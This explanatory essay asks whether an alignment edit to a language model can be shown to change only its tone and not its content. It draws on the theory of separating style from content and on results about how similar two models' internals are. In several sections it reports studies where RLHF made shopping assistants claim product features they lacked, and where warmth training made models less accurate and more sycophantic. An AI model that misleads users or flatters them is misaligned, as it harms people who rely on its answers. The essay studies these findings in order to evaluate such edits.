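# Can an alignment edit be shown to change only style and not content?

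## What the claim says and what it could mean

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large body of text. Developers rarely release one without first adjusting it to answer questions, turn down some requests and keep to a certain manner. An alignment edit is any change intended to make a model behave as wanted, whether by further training or by altering the model's internal computation while it runs. The original model is the model before the edit, and the edited model is the model after it. People who make such edits often say that they change only style (tone, format, length, wording) and not content (what the model asserts).

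The best-known version of this claim is the superficial alignment hypothesis. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, the first stage of training on raw text, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". The model has seen forum posts, manuals, film scripts and much else, and alignment selects the formats that read like a helpful assistant. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment. They tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 hand-picked prompts and answers, and human judges rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. This result supports the claim that a small dataset can be effective more directly than the claim that only style changed, because the judges compared which answers they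 liked and nobody checked the tuned model's facts against the untuned model's. Critics have since pointed to tasks on which performance levels off only after much more tuning.

The claim is appealing because, if an edit reaches only style, every check that a developer ran on the original model's knowledge still counts. A hospital that had tested a model's medical answers could make the model friendlier without retesting them. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users that choosing another personality "does not change what ChatGPT can or cannot do". Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, point out that developers who treat a model's persona as a separate training goal assume, usually without saying so, that style and substance are independent.

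Suppose a model is edited to sound warmer, and the question is whether only its style changed. Before the edit, it gives this plain medical answer: "The X-ray shows possible pneumonia in the right lung. Take the antibiotic twice a day for seven days. Call us if the fever has not gone by day three." After the edit, it answers: "I'm so sorry you've been feeling this rough. The X-ray shows pneumonia in your right lung, so let's get you on an antibiotic, twice a day for a week. Don't worry, you're in good hands, and you'll be yourself again soon."

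### What an edit acts on

A language model is a probability distribution over text. Given the tokens so far (words or pieces of words), it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole passage is the product of those steps:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The software writes an answer by drawing a token, appending it and repeating. Nothing in the formula separates style from content. Each of the two pneumonia answers is a string with a probability, and an edit for warmth raises the probability of one and lowers that of the other.

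Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, to raise the probability of the token that comes next in the training text. Supervised fine-tuning does the same with a much smaller set of example conversations. In preference tuning, people compare answers, and training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. The usual form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Because people compare whole answers, the training signal doesn't separate any preference for a kind tone from any preference for good news.

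Many edits use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original parameter matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, giving W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 8, that means training about 65,000 numbers to adjust nearly 17 million. A correction this small can still change content, for example by turning every "yes" into a "no".

Some edits leave a model's parameters unchanged and instead alter its activations, the vectors it computes at each layer for each token. A steering vector is a fixed vector v added to the activations while the model runs, replacing an activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. Researchers often compute v by subtracting the average activation on cold text from the average on warm text. They also read activations without changing them. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property,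 such as whether a statement is true, from the activations alone. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not that the model uses it.

### Three readings of "only style changed"

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, complain that the hypothesis leaves "knowledge", "capabilities" and "subdistribution of formats" undefined. The everyday claim has the same slack. Someone who says that an edit changed only style could mean any of the following:

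- **Same answers.** Given the same questions, the edited model gives the same answers in other words.
- **Same representations.** The activations that encode facts inside the model are as they were.
- **Same beliefs.** What the model treats as true, across questions, contexts and uses, is as it was.

It would be convenient if these formed a ladder, so that establishing one gave you the others for free. They don't.

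An edit can change either a model's answers or its representations while leaving the other the same. In one part of a standard model, two matrices are applied in sequence, with only a weighted average between them. If an edit multiplies the earlier matrix by some invertible matrix R and the later one by R's inverse, the two changes cancel. Every output stays the same, up to rounding, but the activations in between look quite different, and a probe trained on the original model would misread them. If an edit instead adds a constant to the score of the word "yes" at the last step of the computation, the answers differ even though all the earlier activations on any given text match the original's exactly.

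The same two constructions show that a model's representations can change without its beliefs changing, and the reverse. The cancelling change alters the model's activations but leaves its behavior identical everywhere, so it would be odd to say that its beliefs had changed. A last-step edit could suppress the doubt about the pneumonia wherever that doubt would matter, such as in the diagnosis, a summary for a colleague, or the choice of further tests. A probe would still find "possible" in the earlier layers, but nothing the model does would depend on it. People can argue about whether the model still believes that the diagnosis is uncertain, and criteria for belief need a separate discussion, but if belief means what the model treats as true in use, then the model no longer believes it.

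Answers and beliefs are the pair that has been tested experimentally. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied shopping assistants that had private information about whether a product had the feature a customer wanted. Before RLHF, the assistant claimed the feature in 11.8% of the cases where its information said the product lacked it, and in 20.9% of the cases where it had no information. After RLHF, these figures rose to 67.9% and 84.5%. They also asked the model the question in multiple-choice form and used the probability of the first token of its reply as a measure of belief. They concluded that the model had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth more than confused about it. By this measure, its beliefs changed much less than its answers. But the measure is weak, because a multiple-choice reply is still an output, so the study compared two kinds of answer.

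The warmth experiments of Ibrahim and colleagues come close to the reverse case. They fine-tuned five models on conversations rewritten in a warmer tone. On standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, the warm models scored about as well as the originals, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. On open-ended factual and medical questions, their error rate rose by 7.43 percentage points on average, and the gap reached 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad. Someone who looked only at the test scores would have reported "same answers", but what the warm models treated as true varied with the user's mood. The tests and the conversations used different questions, so the experiments didn't measure the same fact in both settings. Researchers also dispute how much of the damage comes from warmth and how much from retraining itself. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat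 for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) tries to settle this by adding a model trained on the same data without the change of tone. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports a related gap between the traits that models ascribe to themselves and how they behave in tasks.

### Where the warm answer stops being style

In the pneumonia rewrite, "a week" for "seven days", "let's" and the sympathetic opening are plainly changes of style. The lung, the drug and the dose are plainly content, and the rewrite left them unchanged. "You'll be yourself again soon" is also content, because it is a prognosis and the plain answer gave none.

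Additions like that are common. Luo, Harandizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Collaboration*, asked a language model to make 163 doctors' replies to prostate cancer patients after surgery more empathetic while preserving their meaning. Two urologists flagged 32 of the rewrites. Thirteen of those recommended a follow-up that the doctor hadn't mentioned, eleven contained a clinical assumption or error, four gave unneeded advice, and four were falsely reassuring or needlessly alarming.

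*Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) treats hedges such as "possible" as part of clinical meaning, because a possible diagnosis may call for more imaging while a definite one leads straight to treatment. A style guide might class the same words as tone. In the study, three models rewrote hospital documents in plain language for patients. Of the diagnoses and findings that survived the rewrite, the models kept the original level of certainty for only 34 to 39% and turned 43 to 45% into flat assertions. Explicitly instructing them to keep the hedges raised the share that kept its original certainty to 43 to 48%. The labels came from a rule-based program that reviewers found right 82% of the time, so the exact figures are rough, but labelling noise does not explain a shift that large and lopsided. A standard measure of textual similarity barely registered the loss, with scores of around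 82% in every condition. The one model tested further could name the right level of certainty 78% of the time when asked directly, so it could recognise the distinction even though it often failed to preserve it when rewriting.

Doctors seem to agree that hedges are part of the content. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compares AI-drafted medical notes with the versions that clinicians signed off. Clinicians removed 6,990 hedges from the passages they replaced and added 10,381. Some of that may be legal caution, but few busy people would make these changes if they thought hedges were only style.

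The fever instruction is a harder case because leaving it out makes no sentence in the warm answer false. Checking only whether the plain answer supports each statement in the warm one would miss the omission, so the check must also cover whether the warm answer keeps what the plain one says. Liang and colleagues count misleading by selective truth, or paltering, as a form of disregard for the truth. Their example is praising a fund's past returns while leaving out its high risks. Innocent omissions are also common. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, a help page for settings that are supposed to "keep the same capabilities, but adjust the vibe", shows two sample answers to a request for job interview tips. The warmer answer leaves out the other's advice to research the company and confirm the logistics.

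An answer can mislead through emphasis even when it leaves nothing out. The preprint of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) includes a warm model's answer about high doses of a drug for a heart-rhythm disorder. The answer starts with nausea, vomiting and diarrhoea and ends with "or even heart palpitations", so a worried spouse would probably watch for the wrong symptoms.

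"Don't worry, you're in good hands" asserts almost nothing, yet a patient whose fever persists on day three may take it as advice not to call. Researchers' instructions to rewriting models differ on whether such reassurance counts as content. The prompt in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* tells the model to keep all facts unchanged, asks for "sincere reassurance", and describes the task as changing only the style. Luo and colleagues use two standards within one study. Their fact-extraction prompt discards "Don't worry" and "You're in good hands" as non-facts, while their stricter editing prompt forbids false reassurance as a breach of the doctor's message.

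So the verdict on the pneumonia answer depends on how much content is supposed to include:

| Change in the warm answer | Content is findings, forecasts and instructions | …plus confidence | …plus implication |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A week" for "seven days" | style | style | style |
| Quick recovery promised | content | content | content |
| Fever instruction dropped | content | content | content |
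| "Possible" dropped | style | content | content |
| "Don't worry" added | style | style | content |

If a developer restored the fever instruction and cut the promise of recovery, the edit would pass or fail as a pure style change depending entirely on whether confidence and implication count as content. The case for counting confidence as content is strong, because a 60% chance of pneumonia and a 99% chance are different claims about the patient and call for different decisions. Implication is harder to classify because it depends on the reader. "Don't worry" is harmless to someone who would have called the clinic anyway. A developer's claim that an edit changed only style can't be tested until the developer says whether confidence and implication count as content.

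## When style and content can be separated in principle

Once a developer has said what counts as content, somebody still has to find it in the data. Statisticians have studied a general form of this problem for decades. They suppose that a hidden process produces each observation x from a content variable c and a style variable s:

x = f(c, s)

Analysts observe only x. They assume the latent variables c and s to explain it, and they usually don't know the mixing function f either. For the pneumonia answer, c could represent the diagnosis, its certainty and the dose, s could represent the warmth and the length, and f would turn them into sentences. If the observations determine c and s, analysts can use the data to tell whether an edit changed c. Otherwise, two analysts can fit the same answers equally well and disagree about which part is style.

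This property is called identifiability. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call a model identifiable if different parameter settings always give different distributions of data, so that P_θ = P_θ′ implies θ = θ′. In one of their counterexamples, a computer simulates a coin toss by drawing a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ and reporting heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so μ = 1, σ = 2 and μ = 2, σ = 4 give the same chance, and no number of tosses can distinguish the two settings.

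The useful standard for separating style and content is block identification, which requires that the recovered content ĉ equal h(c) for some invertible function h. Then ĉ contains all the information in c and nothing else, though possibly in different coordinates. Strict identifiability is unnecessary here because changing coordinates this way loses no information, just as converting a dose from grams to milligrams loses none.

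### Why a pile of answers is not enough

Suppose that c is a single number, the certainty of the diagnosis, and s is a single number, the warmth of the tone. They are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). Now turn the axes by 45 degrees to get two new factors:

a = (c + s)/√2  and  b = (c − s)/√2

Each new factor has mean 0 and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and for jointly normal variables zero covariance means independence. So the pair (a, b) has exactly the distribution that (c, s) had. The old factors are easy to get back, as c = (a + b)/√2 and s = (a − b)/√2. An analyst can therefore write down a different mixing function,

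f′(a, b) = f((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2),

which generates every observation with the same probability as before.

Suppose this analyst labels *a* as "warmth" and *b* as "certainty". The fit is perfect, but raising *a* by one unit raises true warmth and true certainty by 0.71 each. Turning up "warmth" therefore also makes the diagnosis firmer, and no observation contradicts the label. *Variance Fingerprints* (Smith, 2026) gives the same example with a shape on a screen. One system learns the shape's horizontal and vertical position, another learns their sum and difference, and both retain the same information.

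Independent component analysis (ICA), a classical method for unmixing signals, relies on sources that are not normally distributed. A scatter plot of two independent standard normal variables is round, so rotating it changes nothing. If the variables are uniform instead, the plot is a square, and rotating it visibly changes it. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) shows that if f is linear and invertible and there is no noise, the independent sources can be separated as long as at most one of them is normal.

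When f can be nonlinear, independence is not enough to identify the factors. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove a general impossibility theorem for any two or more independent factors with a probability density. The proof replaces each factor by its percentile, which makes it uniform, converts each percentile to a standard normal value, rotates the result, and then reverses the first two steps. For example, if c and s are uniform between 0 and 1, the point (0.9, 0.5) becomes (1.28, 0), a 45-degree rotation takes it to (0.91, 0.91), and converting back gives (0.82, 0.82). The new factors have the same distribution as the old ones, yet almost everywhere each new factor depends on every old one. There are infinitely many such maps, one for each suitable rotation. A method that uses only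 the observations can't determine which version generated them, so if it separates the factors correctly under one version, it mixes them under another.

Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, had already shown that there are always infinitely many solutions when the mixing functions are unrestricted. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the underlying construction to Georges Darmois in 1952. It starts with any continuous quantity x₁ that can be computed from the data. For each observation, it then takes the percentile of a second quantity x₂ among cases with the same x₁. That percentile is uniformly distributed whatever the value of x₁, so it is independent of x₁. Practically anything can therefore pass for an independent factor, including a quantity that mixes certainty with warmth in any proportion.

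The theorem is narrower than people often assume. It covers independent factors and arbitrary generating processes, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent factors. As they acknowledge, real data may have structure that favours the right answer, but someone has to supply that structure as an assumption. They trained more than 12,000 models and found no way to identify the ones that separated the factors well without using labels.

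### What pairs make possible

One way out comes from von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*. They wanted to explain why image systems learn so well from altered copies of the same picture, such as a photograph and a recoloured crop of it. Instead of a pile of separate observations, they assume pairs:

x = f(c, s)  and  x̃ = f(c, s̃)

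The rest of the assumptions matter a great deal for what follows.

- **Content invariance.** Both members of a pair have exactly the same c.
- **Changing style.** In each pair, a random subset of the style factors changes. Every style factor has some chance of being in that subset, and its new value can land anywhere in at least a small neighbourhood of the old one.
- **A smooth, invertible f.** Each observation corresponds to one setting of (c, s), and small changes in either direction stay small.
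- **No gaps.** The latent variables are continuous, and their joint density is positive almost everywhere.

The analyst must also know how many content factors there are. But content (c) and style (s) don't need to be independent, which improves on the older theory.

Now train an encoder g, a function that turns each observation into as many numbers between 0 and 1 as there are content factors. Choose the g that minimises

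E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x))

The first term penalises the encoder for giving different outputs to the two members of a pair. A constant output would avoid this penalty entirely, but it would score badly on the second term, the entropy H, which rewards outputs that spread out.

The proof that this recovers content has three steps. First, some encoder achieves the best possible score on both terms at once, since one can compute c from x and reshape it into a uniform distribution. Every other minimiser must match that score, so its output is uniform and agrees across almost every pair. Second, suppose the output of such an encoder depended on some style factor. Then in some region, changing that factor would change the output. Because style does change there in a fraction of the pairs, the two members would sometimes disagree, which contradicts the first step. The output therefore depends on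 c alone. Third, a smooth function that turns c into a uniform distribution of the same dimension can't fold or flatten it, so the function is invertible, which establishes block identification.

In simulations with five content and five style factors, von Kügelgen and colleagues could predict the true content from the learned representation almost perfectly, with R² (the share of variance explained) between 0.98 and 1.00. When the factors were independent, they could predict almost none of the style from it, with an R² of 0.07 or less. When content influenced style, the R² for style rose to 0.80. This is consistent with the theorem, because if grave diagnoses come with a grave tone, anyone who knows the diagnosis can guess the tone. Finding style information in a content representation therefore doesn't by itself show that the separation failed.

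### Why style may not cause content

The theorem allows content to influence style, as it did in that simulation, but not the reverse. In the causal version of the model, content c comes from its own random causes, and style s comes from c plus further random causes. For instance, a doctor's tone depends on the news. If the news depended on the tone, changing s would also change c, and the two members of a pair would no longer share their content. The restriction therefore restates content invariance in causal terms and is not a finding about images or language.

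The theorem's requirement that style not affect content is a strong restriction for a language model. Each token depends on the ones before it, so opening an answer with "Don't worry" changes the probability of every later word, including "pneumonia". The warmth experiments of Ibrahim and colleagues, in which friendlier models made more factual errors, are at least compatible with tone affecting content. The theorem doesn't apply when this happens, which is also the case a developer most wants to rule out.

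### Many domains instead of pairs

Pairs are often unavailable. A museum might have many landscapes by Monet and many by Turner, but it rarely has the same scene painted by both. Several groups have therefore tried to replace pairs with domains, which are separate collections that have the same distribution of content but differ in style.

According to Shrestha and Fu's *Content-Style Learning from Unaligned Domains* (2024), early results on separating style from content required every latent factor to be independent of every other. They also required at least 2d + 1 domains, where d is the number of style factors, so ten style factors would require at least 21 domains. Shrestha and Fu need only two domains and don't require individual factors to be independent, though they still require the content block as a whole to be independent of the style block.

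The key condition is domain variability. For any set A of combinations (c, s) that has positive probability and whose definition involves style, such as "certain diagnosis in a warm tone", at least two domains must give A different probabilities. The method then looks for an encoder whose content output has the same distribution in every domain. If that output partly depended on style, the combinations that put it in some range would form such a set A, and the output's distribution would differ between two domains. The method requires the distributions to match, so the output depends on content only.

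Shrestha and Fu's method also doesn't require knowing the number of factors. This matters because when von Kügelgen and colleagues gave their encoder too many dimensions, it encoded style in the extra ones. Shrestha and Fu give both the content and style blocks more dimensions than they need, then look for the solution whose style block uses as few as possible. This keeps content out of the spare style dimensions.

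Yan, Kong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Counterfactual Generation with Identifiability Guarantees* that independence between the style and content blocks remains a bad fit for language. Praise for a meal uses "tasty" and praise for a film uses "thrilling", so the stylistic vocabulary depends on the subject. They allow this dependence and let both it and the distribution of content vary between domains. Instead of independence, they assume relative sparsity, which means that each style factor influences fewer parts of the text than each content factor does. To recover style as well as content, they must also assume that the two kinds of influence don't overlap completely.

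Relative sparsity is a poor guide to what an alignment edit should leave alone, though it is plausible for the tense of a sentence, which shows up mainly in the verbs. Yan and colleagues count "We ordered the steak" as content and the verdict that it was delicious as style, which is reasonable if the task is to turn good reviews into bad ones. In the pneumonia answer, "possible" and "not" are single words. Judged by how much text they affect, both look more like style than the choice of topic does, even though adding "not" can reverse the diagnosis.

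Timilsina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence*, assume neither independence nor sparsity. They assume instead that very small changes to the latent variables for content and for style always move the observation in perpendicular directions. Content and style may still be statistically dependent. For example, brighter lamps could tend to go with larger rooms, as long as changing the lamp and changing the room alter the picture in perpendicular directions.

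They need this only to recover style, because domain variability and matching distributions already give them the content. If the angles are slightly off, the recovered content is still exact, but the recovered style may contain traces of content, and they bound the size of those traces. This is a problem for anyone checking an edit, because a change in the supposed style factor could then include a small change in the claims in the model's output.

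| Result | Data needed | May style depend on content? | What separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| von Kügelgen and colleagues | Pairs | Yes | Content is identical within a pair |
| Shrestha and Fu | Two or more domains | No | Content has the same distribution in every domain |
| Yan and colleagues | No pairs or style labels | Yes | Style influences less of the text |
| Timilsina and colleagues | Two or more domains | Yes | Matching distributions, plus perpendicular effects to recover style |

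### Where text breaks the assumptions

All four results assume continuous latent variables and a smooth, invertible f. Written language has neither property in any obvious sense. No sentence lies a thousandth of the way from "possible pneumonia" to "definite pneumonia", so small changes and their directions have to be defined on something other than the words, such as the numerical vectors that represent them. Von Kügelgen and colleagues acknowledge that they assume continuous variables. They believe that their results hold more broadly, but their proof does not cover this.

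*Good Views Are Not Enough* (2026) gives some reason for caution. It studies a related way of training encoders, which rewards outputs that look normally distributed. In models with a finite set of scenes, a representation of the scene alone can't look very normal, because it consists of a few separate points. Adding irrelevant variation spreads each point into a cloud, which improves the score and can change which encoder is best. A diagnosis also comes from a finite list, so training an encoder this way on medical answers might reward it for keeping some of the style.

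Invertibility is even harder to justify, because it requires that one can read c and s off the text without ambiguity, and people often write ambiguous sentences. In *I Predict Therefore I Am*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) note that different combinations of emotions can all lead to "This is amazing!", and that the words may not reveal a speaker's intent or tone. Their theory uses discrete variables and does not assume invertibility. They measure ambiguity by ε, the probability that the best guess about the hidden concepts is wrong. Under further conditions, as ε shrinks, a language model's internal representation approaches a linear function of the log-probabilities of those concepts given the text. This guarantee is weaker because it is approximate and leaves the concepts linearly mixed.

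Theorems that rely on a small ε are also weakest where people disagree most about what counts as style. For example, "You'll be yourself again soon" might be meant as a prediction or as comfort. If a reader would put even odds on the two, then ε is 0.5 for that sentence, which is too large for these theorems to be much use.

### What happens when the pair is an edit

Put all that aside, and suppose that text met every assumption. There is an obvious way to apply the paired-view theorem to an alignment edit. Give both models the same prompt, and treat the original model's answer as x and the edited model's answer as x̃. With enough prompts, it looks as though one could recover the content and check that the edit left it alone. (This is an analysis by analogy with von Kügelgen and colleagues' setup. They didn't study edited language models, and it isn't a published theorem.)

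The check is circular because the theorem assumes content invariance, meaning that both answers to a prompt have the same content, and this is the claim being tested. The method recovers whatever the two answers always share, so the edit leaves that part unchanged by definition.

Suppose an edit makes a model more confident by adding about 1.5 to the log-odds of every diagnosis, so that a stated 30% becomes 66%, 60% becomes 87% and 90% becomes 98%. The two answers to a prompt always differ in confidence, so an encoder that kept confidence would be penalized on every pair, and the best encoder drops it. Confidence ends up in the style block and the remaining content matches perfectly. The analyst then reports that the edit changed only style, even though patients whose diagnosis is 50% likely are now told it is more than 80% likely.

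If the shift were exactly 1.5 every time, the theorem would not strictly apply, because it requires style to vary at random around its old value. An encoder could then keep some information about confidence, namely any function of the log-odds that repeats every 1.5 units, since the shift leaves such a function unchanged. It still couldn't keep the confidence itself. Because models sample their answers, a real shift would vary from one answer to the next, and enough variation removes the remaining information too.

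The closest published support is *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, in which Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) study captions that omit some facts about an image and get others wrong. In one example, the image shows a large black cat and the caption describes a red cat without mentioning its size. They prove that, under their assumptions, the best representation depends only on the facts that captions reliably preserve. So if captions generally omit size and sometimes get colour wrong, the representation keeps shape and drops size and colour. Colour is as much a fact about the cat as shape is, but it is dropped because it varies between image and caption. Confidence in the diagnosis would be dropped for the same reason.

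This is consistent with the theorem. Von Kügelgen and colleagues say that the choice of alterations determines which part is content and which is style, and they urge particular care in medical imaging. In their experiments, recolouring images removed hue from the learned content, and cropping them removed position. A designer of image systems can therefore choose alterations that leave the important features unchanged. A developer checking an alignment edit has no such choice, because the edit itself is the alteration, and nobody knows in advance what it changed.

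The method can detect some edits that change content. If an edit changed everything at random, the two answers would share nothing, and the encoder would find no good solution. More generally, if an analyst specifies five content factors and the pairs share only four, the mismatch will show. But the analyst has to know from another source that five is the right number. Comparing the pairs can show how much the answers have in common, but not whether everything that differs is style.

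Treating the two models as two domains, without matching their answers prompt by prompt, is no better than pairing the answers and in one way worse. The multi-domain theorems assume that content has the same *distribution* in both collections. Suppose the edited model swaps two diagnoses, telling everyone with bronchitis that they have pneumonia and the reverse. If the two groups of patients are the same size, each diagnosis is as common as before, so comparing the two collections would not reveal the error. Pairing the answers would at least show that they disagree.

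### What would break the circle

Separating style from content requires a definition of content that comes from outside the comparison. Labels are the simplest option. For each prompt, a clinician could record the diagnosis, certainty and dose given in the answer, without knowing which model wrote it. We could then check whether these chosen quantities changed, instead of looking for what the answers share, and the uniform rise in confidence would be obvious. In *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) conclude more generally from their impossibility theorem that there is an overall need for supervision. The drawback is that labels cover only what they were chosen to record, so labels about diagnosis and dose can't reveal a change in what the model says about drug interactions.

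Another option is to change one fact in the prompt while keeping the patient, the question and the requested tone fixed. For example, the scan report could give a 60% probability of pneumonia in one version and 99% in the other. If the original model writes "possible" for the first and "definite" for the second, that word conveys content, even though it looks like tone. If the edited model writes "You have pneumonia" both times, it has lost a distinction that the original made. The uniform shift in confidence is harder to detect, because the edited model would still respond to the change in the prompt. In that case, the intervention shows that stated confidence is part of the content, and comparing the two models shows that the edit changed it.

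However, interventions can count style as content. Content may cause style, so a scan with graver findings may also make the answer more sombre, and its tone would then respond to the intervention just as the hedge does. Asking for a fixed tone helps if the model follows the instruction. Otherwise someone has to sort the responses into style and content by hand, which brings back the labels.

Smith shows mathematically how a known intervention can rule out the rotation. Suppose the experimenter varies and records a strength t that gives the two factors variances eᵗ and e²ᵗ. At t = 0 both variances are 1, and the rotated factors a and b are as good as the originals. At t = 1 the variances are about 2.7 and 7.4, and the covariance of a and b is half the difference, about −2.3. The rotated factors are now correlated while the true ones are still independent, so an analyst who requires independence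 at every strength can reject the rotation. Smith proves a general version under further assumptions and recovers the factors almost perfectly in synthetic tests. In the image tests, he built the alterations to target factors he already knew, so the extra information came from the experimenter.

The same applies to every anchor. For example, if the clinicians are told to record the disease and ignore hedges, they will give "possible pneumonia" and "pneumonia" the same label, and an edit that removes every hedge will pass as a change of style only.

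## Why matching outputs do not settle what is inside a language model

Labels show only whether an edit changed what somebody labeled. For everything else, a developer might try to infer the internals from the outputs. If the edited model matches the original in everything but tone, perhaps its internals match too. In a precise mathematical version, the question is whether two models that give exactly the same probability to every next token after every text must also match internally.

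### Models that match exactly

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, answer it for a model's last layer. By its final step, a language model has turned the text so far, x, into a vector f(x), the embedding. Each token y has a vector of its own, g(y), the unembedding. The model multiplies the two entry by entry and adds up the results, which gives the token's score, or logit. It then turns the logits into probabilities:

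p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)), summing over all tokens y′

The logits depend only on the products of embeddings and unembeddings, so different vectors can produce the same logits. For example, if you double the first entry of every embedding and halve the first entry of every unembedding, each logit stays the same. More generally, if you apply any invertible matrix to the embeddings, a matching matrix on the unembeddings can cancel it, just as R's inverse cancelled R earlier. An embedding can also contain entries that don't affect any logit. If the third entry of every unembedding is zero, then the embeddings (2, 1, 7) and (2, 1, −3) lead to the same probabilities, and a model could store anything in that entry.

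Marconato and colleagues prove that when two models have matching outputs, the parts of their embeddings that affect the output are the same up to an invertible linear map. The other parts can differ arbitrarily, but in practice there may be no such parts. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, point out that GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and embeddings with only thousands of entries, so its tokens easily span every direction.

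If two models' embeddings satisfy f(x) = A f′(x) and a linear probe with weights w works on the first model, then a probe with weights Aᵀw works equally well on the second, because w·f(x) = (Aᵀw)·f′(x). In Marconato and colleagues' example, a model reads a text followed by the question "Is the text written in English?" The property is linear if a probe on the embedding of the text alone, without the question, reproduces the model's relative probabilities of "yes" and "no". Either all models with the same distribution have this linear property or none do, as long as it lies in the part of the embedding that affects the output. A property that depends on entries that don't affect the output can hold in one model and fail in another with the same distribution.

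The guarantee covers only whether some probe exists, so the old probe may still misread the new model, as it did after the cancelling edit. A linear map can also change the angles between directions. For example, it can send the perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. A change in the angle between a "truth" direction and a "warmth" direction therefore doesn't by itself show that the model represents anything differently.

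The theorem's main limitation for checking an alignment edit is that it assumes the two models give identical probabilities. An edit for warmth must change some probabilities to have any effect, so the theorem never applies to it exactly. The theorem also covers only the last layer. Two models could compute the same final embedding in quite different ways, and Nielsen and colleagues describe the extension to earlier layers as an open problem.

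### Models that nearly match

Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can have almost the same output distributions even when no linear map comes close to turning one model's embeddings into the other's. Their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of how far apart two distributions are, can be arbitrarily close to zero. It averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, weighting each token by how often the first model would produce it.

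In a two-dimensional version of the construction, the tokens' unembeddings lie around a circle, and the embedding of each text points towards the token that should come next. A second model is built by shuffling the tokens around the circle and moving the embeddings with them. Lengthening all the unembeddings makes both models assign more probability to the same next token, so the divergence between their outputs shrinks, but the embeddings don't change. In a numerical version, lengthening the unembeddings from 3 to 18 cut the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. Over the same range, a measure of linear similarity that would be 1 for a perfect match never rose above 0.001.

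Two models with nearly the same outputs can differ in which tokens they represent as close together, and so in which wrong answer ranks second. If both give "pneumonia" a probability of 99.99%, the divergence between their outputs hardly depends on whether the runner-up is "bronchitis" or "fracture". But that difference might matter a good deal when the question changes slightly.

The experimental evidence for this is weaker than the proof. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with two-dimensional embeddings on a standard ten-category dataset. In one run the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another between the cars and the horses, although the two classifiers had almost the same test loss. But the divergence between these two models was about 1.1, which is not small, so they illustrate how categories can be rearranged more than they illustrate the theorem. In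 other tests on synthetic data, wider networks learned more similar representations, so the representations of large language models may differ less than the worst case allows.

A stricter measure, the distance between logits, does give a guarantee. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the root mean square difference between two models' logits is small enough, their last-layer embeddings must be close to linearly related. The measure is stricter because it is still sensitive to differences between very unlikely tokens. Tokens with probabilities of one in a million and one in a billion are both practically absent from a model's answers, but their log-probabilities differ by 6.9.

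If every token's probability is at least some floor τ, the squared logit distance is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, because the probabilities sum to one. The multiplier is therefore at least 23 million, so a divergence of 0.001 guarantees only that the squared distance is below about 23,000. Nielsen and colleagues conclude in the 2026 paper that the bound gives no meaningful control over logit distance in practice, and they show that its dependence on τ can't be improved much.

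They also tested this in distillation, where a student model learns to imitate a teacher. On a set of images, a student trained to minimise KL divergence largely lost the teacher's linear encoding of visual attributes, while a student trained to match logits kept it much better. Distillation is not an alignment edit, but the same problem applies when comparing an original model with an edited one. Most such comparisons use sampled answers, which are a coarser measure than KL divergence or logits. If two models' representations can differ greatly even when the KL divergence between the models is tiny, they can also differ greatly when a few hundred sampled answers agree.

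### Many steering vectors for one behaviour

Those results compare whole models. For an edit that adds a steering vector v to the activations, the narrower question is whether v's effect on the output determines v. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that it doesn't.

Adding a steering vector v to the activations with a small strength α changes the logits by approximately αJv, where J is the Jacobian, a table of how much each logit moves per unit of change in each activation. The null space of J contains every vector v₀ with Jv₀ = 0. Adding such a vector to v leaves αJv unchanged, since J(v + v₀) = Jv. So if the null space contains a nonzero vector, infinitely many steering vectors have the same effect on the logits, to this approximation.

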